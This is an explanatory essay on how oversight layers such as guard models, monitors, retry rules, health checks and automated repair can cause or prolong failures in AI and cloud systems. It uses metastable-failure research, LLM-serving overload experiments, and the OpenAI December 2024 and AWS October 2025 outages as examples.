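# When AI oversight causes the failure: monitors, filters, retries and automatic repair that do harm

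## What it means for oversight to cause the harm

On December 11, 2024, engineers at OpenAI installed a new monitoring service across their computer clusters to improve reliability. The service made thousands of machines run resource-intensive queries at once, which overwhelmed the software that manages the clusters. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and video generator Sora failed or ran badly for almost four hours, and its interface for outside developers was affected for more than four hours, according to the company's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

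An oversight layer is any component that someone adds to watch, check, block, retry or repair what an AI system does. Monitors record what the system does, filters block some of its inputs and outputs, retry rules repeat failed requests, and repair programs try to fix what has broken. An iatrogenic failure is harm that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the oversight layer. Some of the best-documented cases come from the cloud and network services on which AI products run, including OpenAI's outage, in which the infrastructure failed but no AI model misbehaved.

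The medical term "iatrogenic" joins the Greek for physician to a suffix meaning "produced by", and Merriam-Webster's *iatrogenic* gives 1920 as its first known use. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* (Morris, McCloskey and Bulman, 2022) traces the term to a 1924 psychiatry textbook by Bleuler, who was referring to patients who reacted badly to what a doctor told them. Physicians revived it after the Second World War, when penicillin and other new drugs caused many adverse reactions. One of them wrote that such illnesses "would not have occurred if sound therapeutic procedure had not been employed". The word "sound" matters because harm can be iatrogenic without anyone making a mistake, as with a bruise from a blood test. De Kok grants this point in *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, while proposing a new term for harm that AI does to patients. The philosopher Ivan Illich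 later used the word to criticize modern medicine as a whole, and Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, applies it to AI, describing a filter that creates the conditions that trigger it.

### The comparison with and without the layer

That early medical definition contains the test for an iatrogenic failure. We compare what happened with what would have happened if the oversight layer had been absent or idle, and attribute the difference to the layer.

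Suppose a company's AI agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one. A guard model, a separate AI model that approves or blocks another model's inputs, outputs or actions, reads each command before it runs. The guard approves a command that deletes records nobody has copied yet. The company would have lost those records without the guard too, so the guard failed to prevent the harm but didn't cause it.

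Even when it works as intended, the same guard adds a second to every command and occasionally holds back a harmless one until an employee releases it.

Now suppose the guard approves the command that removes a customer from the old database but blocks the harmless command that adds the same customer to the new one. The customer is then missing from both. Without the guard, both commands would have run, so the guard started this failure. Oversight can also prolong a failure it did not start. Suppose a burst of traffic slows the new database for a minute, and a rule that resends unanswered commands keeps it overloaded for an hour. The burst caused the first minute of the slowdown, and the rule caused the other fifty-nine. Only the missing customer and the hour-long slowdown are iatrogenic failures.

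Comparing what happens with and without the guard does not separate a drawback from a failure, since removing the guard would also remove the second of delay. The guard has caused a failure if something that worked stops working. Deciding this takes judgement because there is no sharp boundary between the two. Every check has a false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags or blocks. Wrongly stopping one message in a thousand is a drawback of a filter, but stopping every message on a Monday morning is an outage.

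### Where the layers sit in an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that acts through other software instead of only answering in text. Designs vary, but a request usually travels something like this:

1. A user asks for something, such as a corrected delivery address. An input filter or guard model may read the request first and turn it away.
2. The agent's software sends the request to the model (the model call). If no answer comes back in time, a retry rule sends it again.
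3. The model proposes an action. A guard model reads the proposal and approves or blocks it.
4. If the action is risky enough, the software pauses and asks a person for approval.
5. The software carries out the action (the tool call), here a command to the customer database. A second retry rule covers failures at this point.
6. A validator inspects the result. If it finds an error, a repair loop hands the error message to the model and asks for another attempt, which starts again from the model call.

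Monitors sit beside the whole path. They log each step, send alerts to engineers and sometimes restart parts that look unhealthy.

On this list, only the model call and the tool call do the user's work. The layers around them mostly stop things or send them back. Anything sent back goes through the same checks and servers again, so a layer can turn one failure into several.

### Feedback above and below one

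Whether failures keep spreading depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If R is 0.5, a hundred failures cause fifty more, those fifty cause twenty-five, and the total levels off at about two hundred. When R is below one, each initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures, counting itself, so the total is ten when R is 0.9. When R is above one, the total keeps growing until someone breaks the loop or nothing is left to fail. At 1.1, each round has 10% more failures than the last, so a single failure leads to more than a hundred per round after fifty rounds.

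When a model repairs a program in a loop, its patches sometimes introduce new defects. If every ten patches introduce five defects, the loop eventually finishes. If they introduce twelve, each pass adds more defects than it fixes, and the loop runs until it hits a preset limit.

An oversight layer can therefore do harm by adding initial failures or by raising R. A higher R is easy to overlook because the layer may still be catching failures. For example, a system with 100 initial failures a month and an R of 0.5 has 200 failures a month in total. Suppose its owners add a layer that stops half of the initial failures but raises R to 0.8 through its retries and repairs. The remaining 50 initial failures then lead to 250 failures a month in total, which is 50 more than before the layer was added.

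R also changes with conditions. Resending a request does little harm when a server has spare capacity but a good deal when it has none, so the same retry rule can have an R below one for months and then above one for an afternoon. The trigger is the event that first pushes a system into the bad state, and the sustaining effect is the feedback that keeps it there after the trigger has gone.

### What engineers already knew about safety devices

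People suspected that protective devices bring their own failures long before there were AI agents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his version of this idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), the updated edition of his 1984 book, describes two properties of dangerous systems. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another fast, there is little slack, and operators cannot isolate a failed part. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody foresaw, and he called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if they are rare.

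Perrow's argument includes safety devices because they are extra parts, and extra parts interact. He drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had examined failures that strike several components at once. Engineers' main defence against these failures was to add redundant components, but Hagen held that these components were also the main source of the failures. Nichols and Wildavsky made the same complaint to regulators in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, arguing that each new device interacts with the rest of the plant, so the safety benefits of separate devices can't simply be added together.

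The clearest example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that had been added to the reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). In the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the guidance computer encountered a number too large for it, shut down and passed control to an identical backup, which had the same failure a few milliseconds later (Downer, 2009, *When Failure is an Option*). People cite both as failures of redundancy, but only the zirconium caused harm. The coolant would have kept flowing without it, whereas the rocket would have been lost even without the backup computer, which didn't help but did no damage.

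Downer points out that a backup needs further machinery to notice a failure and switch over. That machinery can fail too, and giving it its own backups would start an endless series. The same difficulty applies to guard models. System-safety lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare recommend that a monitor be independent of what it monitors and add as little complexity as possible, but they note that independence is hard to achieve, because a check usually needs access to the information it checks and so may corrupt it.

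Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's argument about redundancy but reject his conclusion as too pessimistic, because redundancy was the only remedy he considered. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Their objection seems right, and it is why better design rules for oversight layers are worth looking for.

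As the United States added guards to its nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might mean less security. Extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describe three ways this could happen: an added part can cause all the others to fail, people who know others are on watch can make less effort, and people who feel protected can take more risks.

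Sagan used aircraft engines to show how adding parts can add danger. He supposed that 40 percent of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for instance by fire. If we assume, for illustration, that each engine fails on one flight in a hundred and that the plane can fly on any one engine, a plane with one engine crashes on 1 percent of flights. With two engines the figure falls to about 0.8 percent, because both rarely fail separately on the same flight. With three it rises to about 1.2 percent, higher than with a single engine, because the third engine adds another chance of fire and almost no protection. Sagan wrote that Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it settled on two engines for the 777.

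People who feel protected by an oversight layer may take less care, which complicates the comparison between having the layer and not having it. Sagan cited research showing that child poisonings went up after laws required childproof caps on aspirin bottles, because parents stopped putting the bottles away in the medicine cabinet. The baseline therefore depends on whether parents know they have no working cap. Similarly, if the guard model that let the deletion through had been idle without anyone knowing, the records would still have been deleted, but if there had been no guard, an employee might have read the command first. When people rely on a check, the fair comparison is with a system whose staff know the check is absent.

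The scope of these arguments is open to dispute. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that the arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more, as Sagan had acknowledged.

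For software, the best-known statement comes from the engineer Lorin Hochstein, who had been reading companies' accounts of their own outages. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, Hochstein (2017) proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to mitigate a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose was to improve reliability. He gave three outages at Amazon's cloud service as examples, including one in 2012 caused by a memory leak in a program that monitored the health of storage servers.

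Three examples don't show how many such incidents there are. Saying that an incident "involved" a safety component also doesn't mean the component caused it, since the component may only have failed to help.

### The incidents nobody writes up

An obvious objection to Hochstein, and to any collection of cases like these, is that companies write reports about outages but seldom about the ones a safety layer prevented. Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that designed safety components block most failures before they become accidents.

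Suppose a service has 1,000 faults a year, each of which would cause an outage unless stopped. Its protective layers stop 990 of them and cause ten outages of their own. The engineers write twenty incident reports and name a protective layer as the cause in half of them. Hochstein's conjecture could well hold for this service, but removing the layers would raise the number of outages from 20 to 1,000. As the layers stop more of the ordinary faults, they account for a larger share of the outages that remain.

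The same imbalance appears in a real case at Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies. Cloudflare has a killswitch for quickly disabling a filtering rule that causes problems, and its engineers had used it to contain a number of earlier incidents. In December 2025 they applied it for the first time to a certain type of rule, causing an outage of about 25 minutes. The company's account, quoted in Hochstein's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), covers the earlier successes in a single sentence, though Hochstein remains "a huge fan of killswitches".

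The history of medicine suggests that reports can also understate how often harm occurs. *The Moment of Patient Safety* (Sirrs, 2024) describes how little Britain's National Health Service knew about the harm its treatment caused. Patients put few grievances in writing, and officials doubted the value of collecting statistics on clinical error. The scale became clear only around 2000, after researchers had gone back through case records and a government report estimated that adverse events occurred in one in ten hospital admissions, or more than 850,000 a year. Small harms from oversight layers probably go unnoticed in the same way, since people rarely write a report about a wrongly blocked request or a retry loop that stops on its own within a minute. Incident reports are good evidence that a mechanism exists and of how it works, but estimating how often it does harm also requires sampling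 ordinary traffic, including on days when nothing seemed to go wrong.

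## Retries that turn a brief fault into a lasting overload

Retrying failed requests works well when faults are scattered. If the network loses one request in a hundred and the software resends each lost request, only about one in ten thousand fails twice. But when requests fail because a server is overloaded, each retry adds to the load.

### From a timeout to a standing overload

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. A database can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. The application that uses it retries each failed request once, so if every request fails, the database receives 560 a second.

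Suppose a network fault holds up all requests for ten seconds, after which they arrive together, and the application waits two seconds for each answer.

1. The database suddenly has 2,800 requests waiting. At 300 a second, the last of them waits more than nine seconds.
2. New requests join the back of the queue. After two seconds the application gives up on each one and sends it again.
3. Nothing removes the abandoned copies, so the database now receives 560 requests a second and the queue grows by 260 a second.
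4. A minute later the wait is about a minute long. Every answer arrives after the application has stopped waiting for it, and every late answer means another retry.

The retry rule keeps the database overloaded until someone intervenes. Without the rule, the database would use its spare capacity of 20 requests a second to clear the backlog, and service would return to normal in about two minutes, so the rule causes the outage beyond that point. This is a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. The network fault is the trigger, and the retries are the sustaining effect.

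The database is still working at full speed. Its throughput is 300 requests a second, but its goodput, the rate of useful answers, is zero. If each of those 300 answers reached a different caller who was still waiting, the overload would end by itself, because only 280 new requests arrive each second. So retries alone can't keep the database overloaded. It also has to spend time on requests that callers have abandoned.

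The trigger can be a loss of capacity instead of a burst of traffic. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which interference from other programs cuts a server's capacity from 1,000 requests a second to 600. The server's normal load is 700 requests a second, but retries double that to 1,400, so it is still overloaded when its full capacity returns.

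Engineers already had names for this kind of failure, such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention that Bronson and colleagues brought to it but thought they overstated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

### How retries multiply

Suppose each attempt fails with probability p and the software allows up to r retries. A second attempt happens with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, so the expected number of attempts is

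1 + p + p² + … + p^r = (1 − p^(r+1)) / (1 − p).

With up to three retries and a 1% failure rate, the average request takes 1.01 attempts. At a 50% failure rate it takes 1.9, and as the failure rate approaches 100% it takes four. Anyone who judges a retry rule by the load it adds on an ordinary day will see a 1% increase, and will not see the fourfold increase until an outage. These figures also assume a fixed failure rate, but in an overload the failure rate rises with the number of attempts.

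Retries at different layers multiply. If n layers each retry r times, one request can become (r + 1)^n attempts. For example, an agent's software might call a gateway, which calls a model provider through a client library, with three retries at each layer. Each layer can then make four attempts for every request it receives, so the provider can receive 64 requests in place of one. This worst case requires every attempt to fail, which may well happen during an outage.

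Huang and colleagues proved that a system always recovers once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. For the database with one retry, the limit is 300/2, or 150 requests a second. With three retries it is 75, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. Above the limit the system is vulnerable. It runs normally until a trigger uses up its spare capacity and lasts long enough for retries to build up.

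Most operators accept this risk because keeping the database below 150 requests a second would mean paying for twice the capacity it normally needs. A cache makes the risk more tempting because, if it answers 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 requests a second. If the cache then fails, all 3,000 reach the database, which is ten times what it can handle.

### The record of real incidents

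Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. They added one from inside Twitter, where two of them worked, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. The paper lists eleven such cases and describes a twelfth, Amazon's outage of December 2021, in which timeouts and retries also caused each other. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable.

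All of these are failures of cloud and internet services, not of AI models. One of them, a Spotify outage in June 2013, also involved a second kind of oversight, logging. The software wrote extra debugging logs for requests that timed out, which added work for the servers when they were already under strain.

"More than half" is a share of the metastable failures the team could recognise, not of all outages. Companies publish reports mainly on their worst failures. Many of the reports also left out important details, and the team marked several cases as only plausibly metastable.

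### When a system can get stuck

The safety limit is cautious, so a service above it may still recover from most disturbances. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) presents a probabilistic model for working out which ones. The model tracks the number of requests in the server's queue and the number waiting to be retried, and calculates whether each is likely to rise or fall.

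In the researchers' main example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. The researchers raised arrivals to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned them to 9.5. The queue filled during the surge and was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended.

Without retries, a simple queue tends to drain when arrivals are below capacity and grow when they are above it, whatever its current length. Retries create a middle range in which a short queue tends to stay short and a long one tends to stay long, so the service's behavior depends on what happened to it earlier. With the other settings held fixed, the server was in this range when between about 9 and 10.5 requests arrived each second, or when the timeout was between about 5 and 10 seconds.

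The server could get stuck whenever its queue had room for more than about 90 requests, however much larger the queue was. At ten requests a second, 90 requests take nine seconds, which is the timeout. If the queue can't hold more work than the server can do within the timeout, few clients will wait long enough to give up.

Alvaro and colleagues also proved that a full queue in their model will almost certainly drain eventually, but the wait can be too long to be much help to an operator. One example with two connected servers needed about ten million seconds, nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour. Cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 a second helped much more, and the single server recovered quickly. The model averages over individual requests, and its predictions differed from the team's more detailed simulations until they adjusted it to match. It takes only milliseconds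 to map where a server gets stuck, while a realistic load test can take a day or more to set up and run.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace metastable failures to a cycle of components, each of which acts to correct its own part of the system but disrupts another part. They argue that the usual definition of a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself, describes the symptom rather than the cause. For example, a client resends unanswered requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server handles requests in order of arrival. Retries soon dominate the queue, many of them for requests the server has already answered, so newer requests go unanswered and the client resends those too. Whether this cycle becomes a lasting failure depends on scheduling, the order in which the components do their work.

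The team reproduced the failure in Nyx, a small programming language they wrote for this purpose. Their server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30, and the client resends unanswered requests every four steps. After a large enough surge, the backlog grew without limit. They report that limiting the number of retries doesn't remove the problem, but that increasing the wait after each retry does. They prefer a third option, in which the server keeps new requests in a separate queue and handles them before any retries, because it doesn't make anyone wait longer.

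They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform that involved no build-up of queued requests. A program managed a pool of servers, each of which was supposed to send it a regular signal. If a server's signal stopped, the program put that server to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became so busy that they missed their signals. The program put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake. The replacements then had to handle the load alone, so they missed their signals too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered. The researchers' redesigned program delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to start.

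The accounts disagree less than they seem to. The servers on the gaming platform missed their signals because they were overloaded, and a large enough cut in traffic would presumably have ended the swings. But the Nyx account is more useful for deciding what to change, because delaying one command was enough, whereas a load calculation would have led operators to add servers or serve fewer customers.

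### What a timeout wastes in a language model

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the caller gives up before the answer is complete, the computing time already used is wasted, and the retry starts again from the prompt.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured how retries prolong an overload in vLLM, a program for running language models on graphics processors (GPUs). They sent it calls with prompts of about 12,000 tokens at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for twelve minutes. Callers gave up after two minutes. When they did not retry, service on Qwen2.5-7B, the model studied most closely, recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. When they retried up to three times, no call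 made in those twelve minutes got an answer on any of the three models tested. Each call became four attempts, which raised the load from 60% of capacity to 2.4 times capacity. Qwen2.5-7B was still completing answers at more than 95% of its full rate, but the callers had already given up on them.

One remedy is to notify vLLM when a caller disconnects so that it can stop working on the call. With retries still on, this raised the share of answered calls from zero to between 12% and 38%, but service did not recover in any run.

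The researchers' traces of Qwen2.5-7B suggest why. The queue held about two minutes' worth of attempts, so a typical retry reached the GPU less than half a second before its deadline. The GPU started processing the prompt, the caller disconnected, vLLM dropped the attempt, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Attempts that vLLM later dropped accounted for 79–85% of all prompt processing.

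vLLM's own counter missed part of this waste. It counts a prompt only when the first token of the answer appears, so it leaves out prompts whose callers disconnected earlier. After the surge, it omitted between a fifth and two thirds of the prompt tokens that vLLM had admitted for processing. A program that used this counter to decide when to add GPUs would have greatly underestimated the load.

The collapse depended on how large a backlog the surge created relative to the timeout. After a surge of 1.5 times capacity, all three models recovered despite the retries, because the backlog was less than a minute of work and callers waited two minutes before timing out. If callers waited ten minutes, the backlog would have to reach about ten minutes of work before the same collapse could happen. The tests used synthetic prompts on one type of GPU, so the percentages may not apply to commercial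 services.

AI agents can also keep a model overloaded without any retries. An agent resends its growing conversation to the model at every step, and the serving software caches the part it has already processed to avoid repeating the work. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubled the arrival rate of new agent sessions for ten minutes. Sessions that started in the following hour had a goodput of 17 an hour, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. Slower calls kept sessions open longer, and the extra sessions pushed one another's conversations out of the cache. The software then had to process those conversations again, which slowed the calls further. In a related test, the researchers ended all the sessions left over from a burst, and service recovered within two minutes.

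This loop contains no oversight layer, so oversight doesn't cause the failure. But because of the loop, an operator who turns off retries during an overload can't count on recovery.

### Remedies and their limits

For retries, the design rule is to keep a server's total work, including retries, below its capacity. Zhang and Wang checked this across 137 test runs. In all 80 that recovered, calls created new work for the model at a rate below capacity. One run stayed at 98% of capacity and still did not recover, so it is wise to leave a margin. Engineers can follow the rule in several ways, most of which involve refusing some requests.

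With **exponential backoff**, the client doubles its wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. It also adds a random delay, known as jitter, so that clients that failed together don't all retry together. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, describes how, without these measures, many agents see the same error, retry at the same fixed interval, and repeatedly hit the provider's rate limit together. In its demonstration, 100 agents switch at once to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Even perfectly spaced requests would take nearly seven minutes to get through, so a random delay of a few seconds wouldn't solve the problem.

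Backoff postpones retries without reducing their number. If 280 new requests reach the database each second and each one fails and is retried, the database still receives 560 a second once the first wait is over. Before the retries arrive, it can work through its backlog, but it has only 20 requests a second to spare, so eight seconds clears just 160 of the 2,800 waiting requests. Backoff works in the Nyx model because the waits can keep growing until the server has caught up. A client that makes only three short waits may never give the server enough time.

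Allowing only one of three layers to retry cuts the worst case from 64 attempts to four. Finding the retries in the other layers can take some searching, because libraries often come with them switched on. OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default, so an agent whose own code adds three retries can make twelve attempts without anyone having planned it. Retries at a single layer can still prevent recovery, as four attempts per call did in all of Zhang and Wang's models.

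A retry budget caps retries as a share of ordinary requests. With a 10% budget, which follows guidance from Google's engineers, load can't exceed 1.1 times normal, however many requests fail. For the database, that is 308 requests a second, still slightly more than it can handle. A 10% budget rules out a lasting retry overload only if normal load is below capacity divided by 1.1, or about 273 requests a second here. Budgets at several layers compound, so three 10% budgets can raise the load by a third.

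Zhang and Wang's models were running at 60% of capacity, so a 10% retry budget left plenty of spare capacity, and it restored service on all three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, 82–85% of the calls that began at least two minutes after the surge got an answer, compared with none without protection. But the budget didn't help callers caught in the surge, about half of whom got an answer with or without it.

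**Circuit breakers.** A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing component altogether for a while. It has three states:

- *Closed:* calls go through as usual while the breaker counts failures.
- *Open:* after too many failures, say half of the last hundred calls, the breaker rejects every call immediately for a set time, such as 30 seconds.
- *Half-open:* the breaker lets a few test calls through. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

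In the database example, a breaker that opens as soon as the 2,800 requests pile up lets the database clear them in less than ten seconds. But if it stays open for the full 30 seconds, it rejects 8,400 new requests, most of which the database could have answered. A breaker can turn a minor fault into an outage if its threshold is too low, and one that counts all failures together may cut off every customer because of one customer's faulty requests. *FailureAtlas* recommends a single breaker for all agents, because separate agents don't coordinate their retries. The threshold then matters more, since opening the shared breaker unnecessarily stops every agent.

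Load shedding means turning some requests away early so that a server can answer the others in time. Engineers used it in more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, but they often had trouble judging how much load to shed. The database with one retry is guaranteed to recover only if new requests fall below 150 a second, though it normally handles 280 without difficulty.

Limiting the length of the queue sheds load automatically. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a limit of 100 calls in vLLM restored service as early as their definition of recovery allowed, but only 41% of the calls made during the surge got an answer, compared with 52% when there was no protection. A limit of 338 calls, about as many as vLLM could complete within the two-minute timeout, restored service in only half of the runs. Another setup let no more than 100 calls into vLLM at a time, held the rest in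 a queue in front of it, served the newest of those first and cancelled abandoned ones. It answered 93–94% of the surge's calls, though many of the answers came late. Serving the newest first makes sense in an overload because the callers at the front of an ordinary queue have waited longest and are about to give up.

The choice of which requests to turn away also matters. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) compared several policies for language-model calls under heavy load. On a balanced mix of jobs, useful output was highest under a policy that delayed or rejected the longest jobs first and never rejected a short one. Another policy treated all jobs alike, rejecting none and delaying a great many. Useful output collapsed under that policy because the overload had moved into the queue.

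Load shedding also depends on how clients respond to rejection. If they retry every rejected request, the server has to use part of its capacity to reject the retries. This is still worthwhile for a language model, because rejecting a call uses almost no capacity compared with answering it. Rejecting a very short request can use about as much capacity as answering it, so it is better to stop such requests before they are sent.

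**Joining retries to work in progress.** A model takes so long to answer that the first attempt is often still waiting or running when the retry arrives. A program in front of the model can connect the retry to that attempt instead of starting a new one. On all three of Zhang and Wang's models, every call made during and after the surge then got an answer, although between a third and a half of the surge's calls got theirs late. Joining retries suits an agent that can't finish its task without the answer, but is less useful to a person who has already closed the window.

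Joining retries to work already in progress can also conflict with other protections. When the researchers combined it with immediate cancellation, vLLM dropped each abandoned attempt before the retry could join it, and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this, because callers retried within three seconds. A retry budget also interfered when the program checked it before looking for existing work. The program then refused more than a thousand retries per run, over half of which could have joined existing work. When it looked for existing work first and applied the budget only to the remaining retries, it refused none.

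## Monitoring and health checks that disable what they watch

Unlike retries, which repeat users' requests, monitoring adds requests that no user made. On a large enough system, these extra requests can overload machines that were working well. Health checks send each server a small test request every few seconds, and the software around them stops using any server that fails, so a faulty check can take working servers out of use. In two infrastructure failures, monitoring overloaded OpenAI's clusters in December 2024, and health checks removed working capacity at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025.

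### The telemetry service that took ChatGPT offline

OpenAI runs its products on Kubernetes, software that groups machines, called nodes, into clusters. A cluster's control plane decides which programs run on which nodes, and its API servers handle queries about the cluster. The data plane consists of the nodes that do the users' work, such as running the model behind ChatGPT. Programs use DNS, the domain name system, to look up each other's network addresses.

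The new telemetry service collected detailed measurements of the control plane. OpenAI later explained that the service's configuration made every node run operations that took more work as the cluster grew. If each of N nodes makes a request that creates load proportional to N, the total load grows with N², so a cluster with 50 times as many nodes has 2,500 times the load.

A hypothetical example shows how a test can miss this. In a test cluster of 150 nodes, each node makes one request a minute, and each request takes an API server 10 milliseconds. Together the requests need 1.5 seconds of computing a minute, which nobody would notice. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes clusters 50 times that size. In a cluster that large, if the time per request grew in proportion to the number of nodes, each request would take half a second, and the 7,500 requests made every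 minute would need more than an hour of computing.

OpenAI's engineers did try the service in a staging cluster, a rehearsal copy of the real system, on December 10, and it caused no trouble. Their main worry was how much processor time and memory the service itself would use, so they measured that in every cluster before the rollout. They didn't measure the load on the API servers, where the cost fell. The next day went as follows, in Pacific time:

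- *2:23 PM:* Engineers merge the change, which starts the rollout.
- *2:51 PM:* The first clusters receive the change. OpenAI gives 3:12 PM as the time of deployment, but its timeline shows a rollout lasting from 2:51 to 3:20.
- *3:13 PM:* Alerts reach engineers.
- *3:16 PM:* Customers see the first faults, and engineers identify the cause.
- *3:20 PM:* The last clusters receive the change.
- *3:27 PM:* Engineers start moving traffic away from the affected clusters.
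- *3:40 PM:* The effect on customers peaks.
- *4:36 PM:* The first cluster recovers.
- *5:45 PM:* ChatGPT and the developer interface are mostly working again.
- *7:38 PM:* All clusters have recovered.

The rollout got so far because of caching. Each node keeps copies of recent DNS answers, so programs could still find one another after the control plane failed, until the copies expired over about 20 minutes. The rollout process mainly checked whether the services were healthy, so during that time it detected little that would make it stop. Changing one large cluster and then waiting half an hour would have exposed the fault before the rollout reached the other clusters. Once the copies had expired, programs sent all their lookups to the DNS servers, which added further load to the control plane.

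Engineers knew the cause three minutes after the first alert, but recovery took more than four hours because removing the telemetry service required sending a command to the API servers, which were too overloaded to accept it. The engineers tried three things at the same time: shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interface to stop new requests, and giving the API servers more computing power. Shrinking a cluster works well when load grows with the square of the number of nodes, because halving the nodes removes three quarters of the load. Even after the API servers recovered, some clusters kept having problems because many services were simultaneously downloading the files they needed.

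This failure was clearly iatrogenic. It was not metastable, at least at first, because the telemetry service was still running and sending requests. The data plane can run largely without the control plane, and the models would have kept answering if their supporting programs had been able to find one another.

OpenAI had seen a milder form of the problem almost seven years earlier. *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes a cluster that slowed down after it passed 1,000 nodes. The API servers were reading more than 500 megabytes a second from the cluster's database because two monitoring tools queried them from every node by default. The load settled after engineers made the tools query less often. Monitoring tools tend to query the API servers from every node partly because a program running on Kubernetes can't get its node's full description from the node itself, as an engineer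 points out in an analysis of the 2024 outage on the blog ahmet.im. Every copy has to ask the API servers instead.

### The AWS automation that deleted a live address

On October 20, 2025, AWS, which rents computing power and storage to other companies, had an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the messaging app Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of other sites and apps went down. The outage began in software that AWS had built to keep its DNS records correct.

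The records belonged to DynamoDB, a database that customers and many other AWS services depend on. DynamoDB divides its traffic among hundreds of load balancers, components that pass each request to a server behind them. A program called the planner monitors the load balancers' health and capacity and writes plans listing the addresses DNS should give out. A second program, the enactor, installs the plans. AWS runs three copies of the enactor in case one fails.

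AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how these programs deleted the address of a working database at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. With plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration, the sequence was this:

1. One enactor picked up plan 110 and checked that it was newer than the plan already installed. An enactor also needs a lock before it can change a record, so that two copies don't write at once. This one failed to get the lock several times in a row and waited after each attempt.
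2. Meanwhile the planner kept writing plans, and another enactor installed plan 145.
3. The slow enactor got the lock and installed plan 110 over plan 145. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The enactor that had installed plan 145 ran a clean-up routine, which deletes very old plans. It deleted plan 110, which was live, and DNS had no addresses left to give for DynamoDB.
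5. No enactor could install a new plan. Each installation also saves the current plan as a version to roll back to, and the whole change is cancelled if either part fails. There was no current plan to save, so every installation failed.

Howard said that AWS would have recovered very quickly if the enactors could have kept installing plans. The rollback feature, meant to speed up recovery, therefore accounts for most of the two and a half hours that DynamoDB was unreachable. Lorin Hochstein, on his blog Surfing Complexity (2025), counts five mechanisms in this failure that were meant to improve reliability: the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing installation and the rollback. All five seemed to him to be good design decisions.

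A fair baseline keeps the automation and removes only the clean-up rule, because no team could maintain DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records by hand. Without that rule, DNS would have given out an outdated list of addresses, most of which would probably have worked.

*Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) lists subsystems added for reliability among the risks that will contribute to outages "until the end of time". That may be true of such subsystems in general, but the AWS fault looks avoidable. After the outage, AWS's engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was sound. Small changes over the years had introduced the fault. A model built at the start would have missed it, but comparing the model with the code after each change might have caught it.

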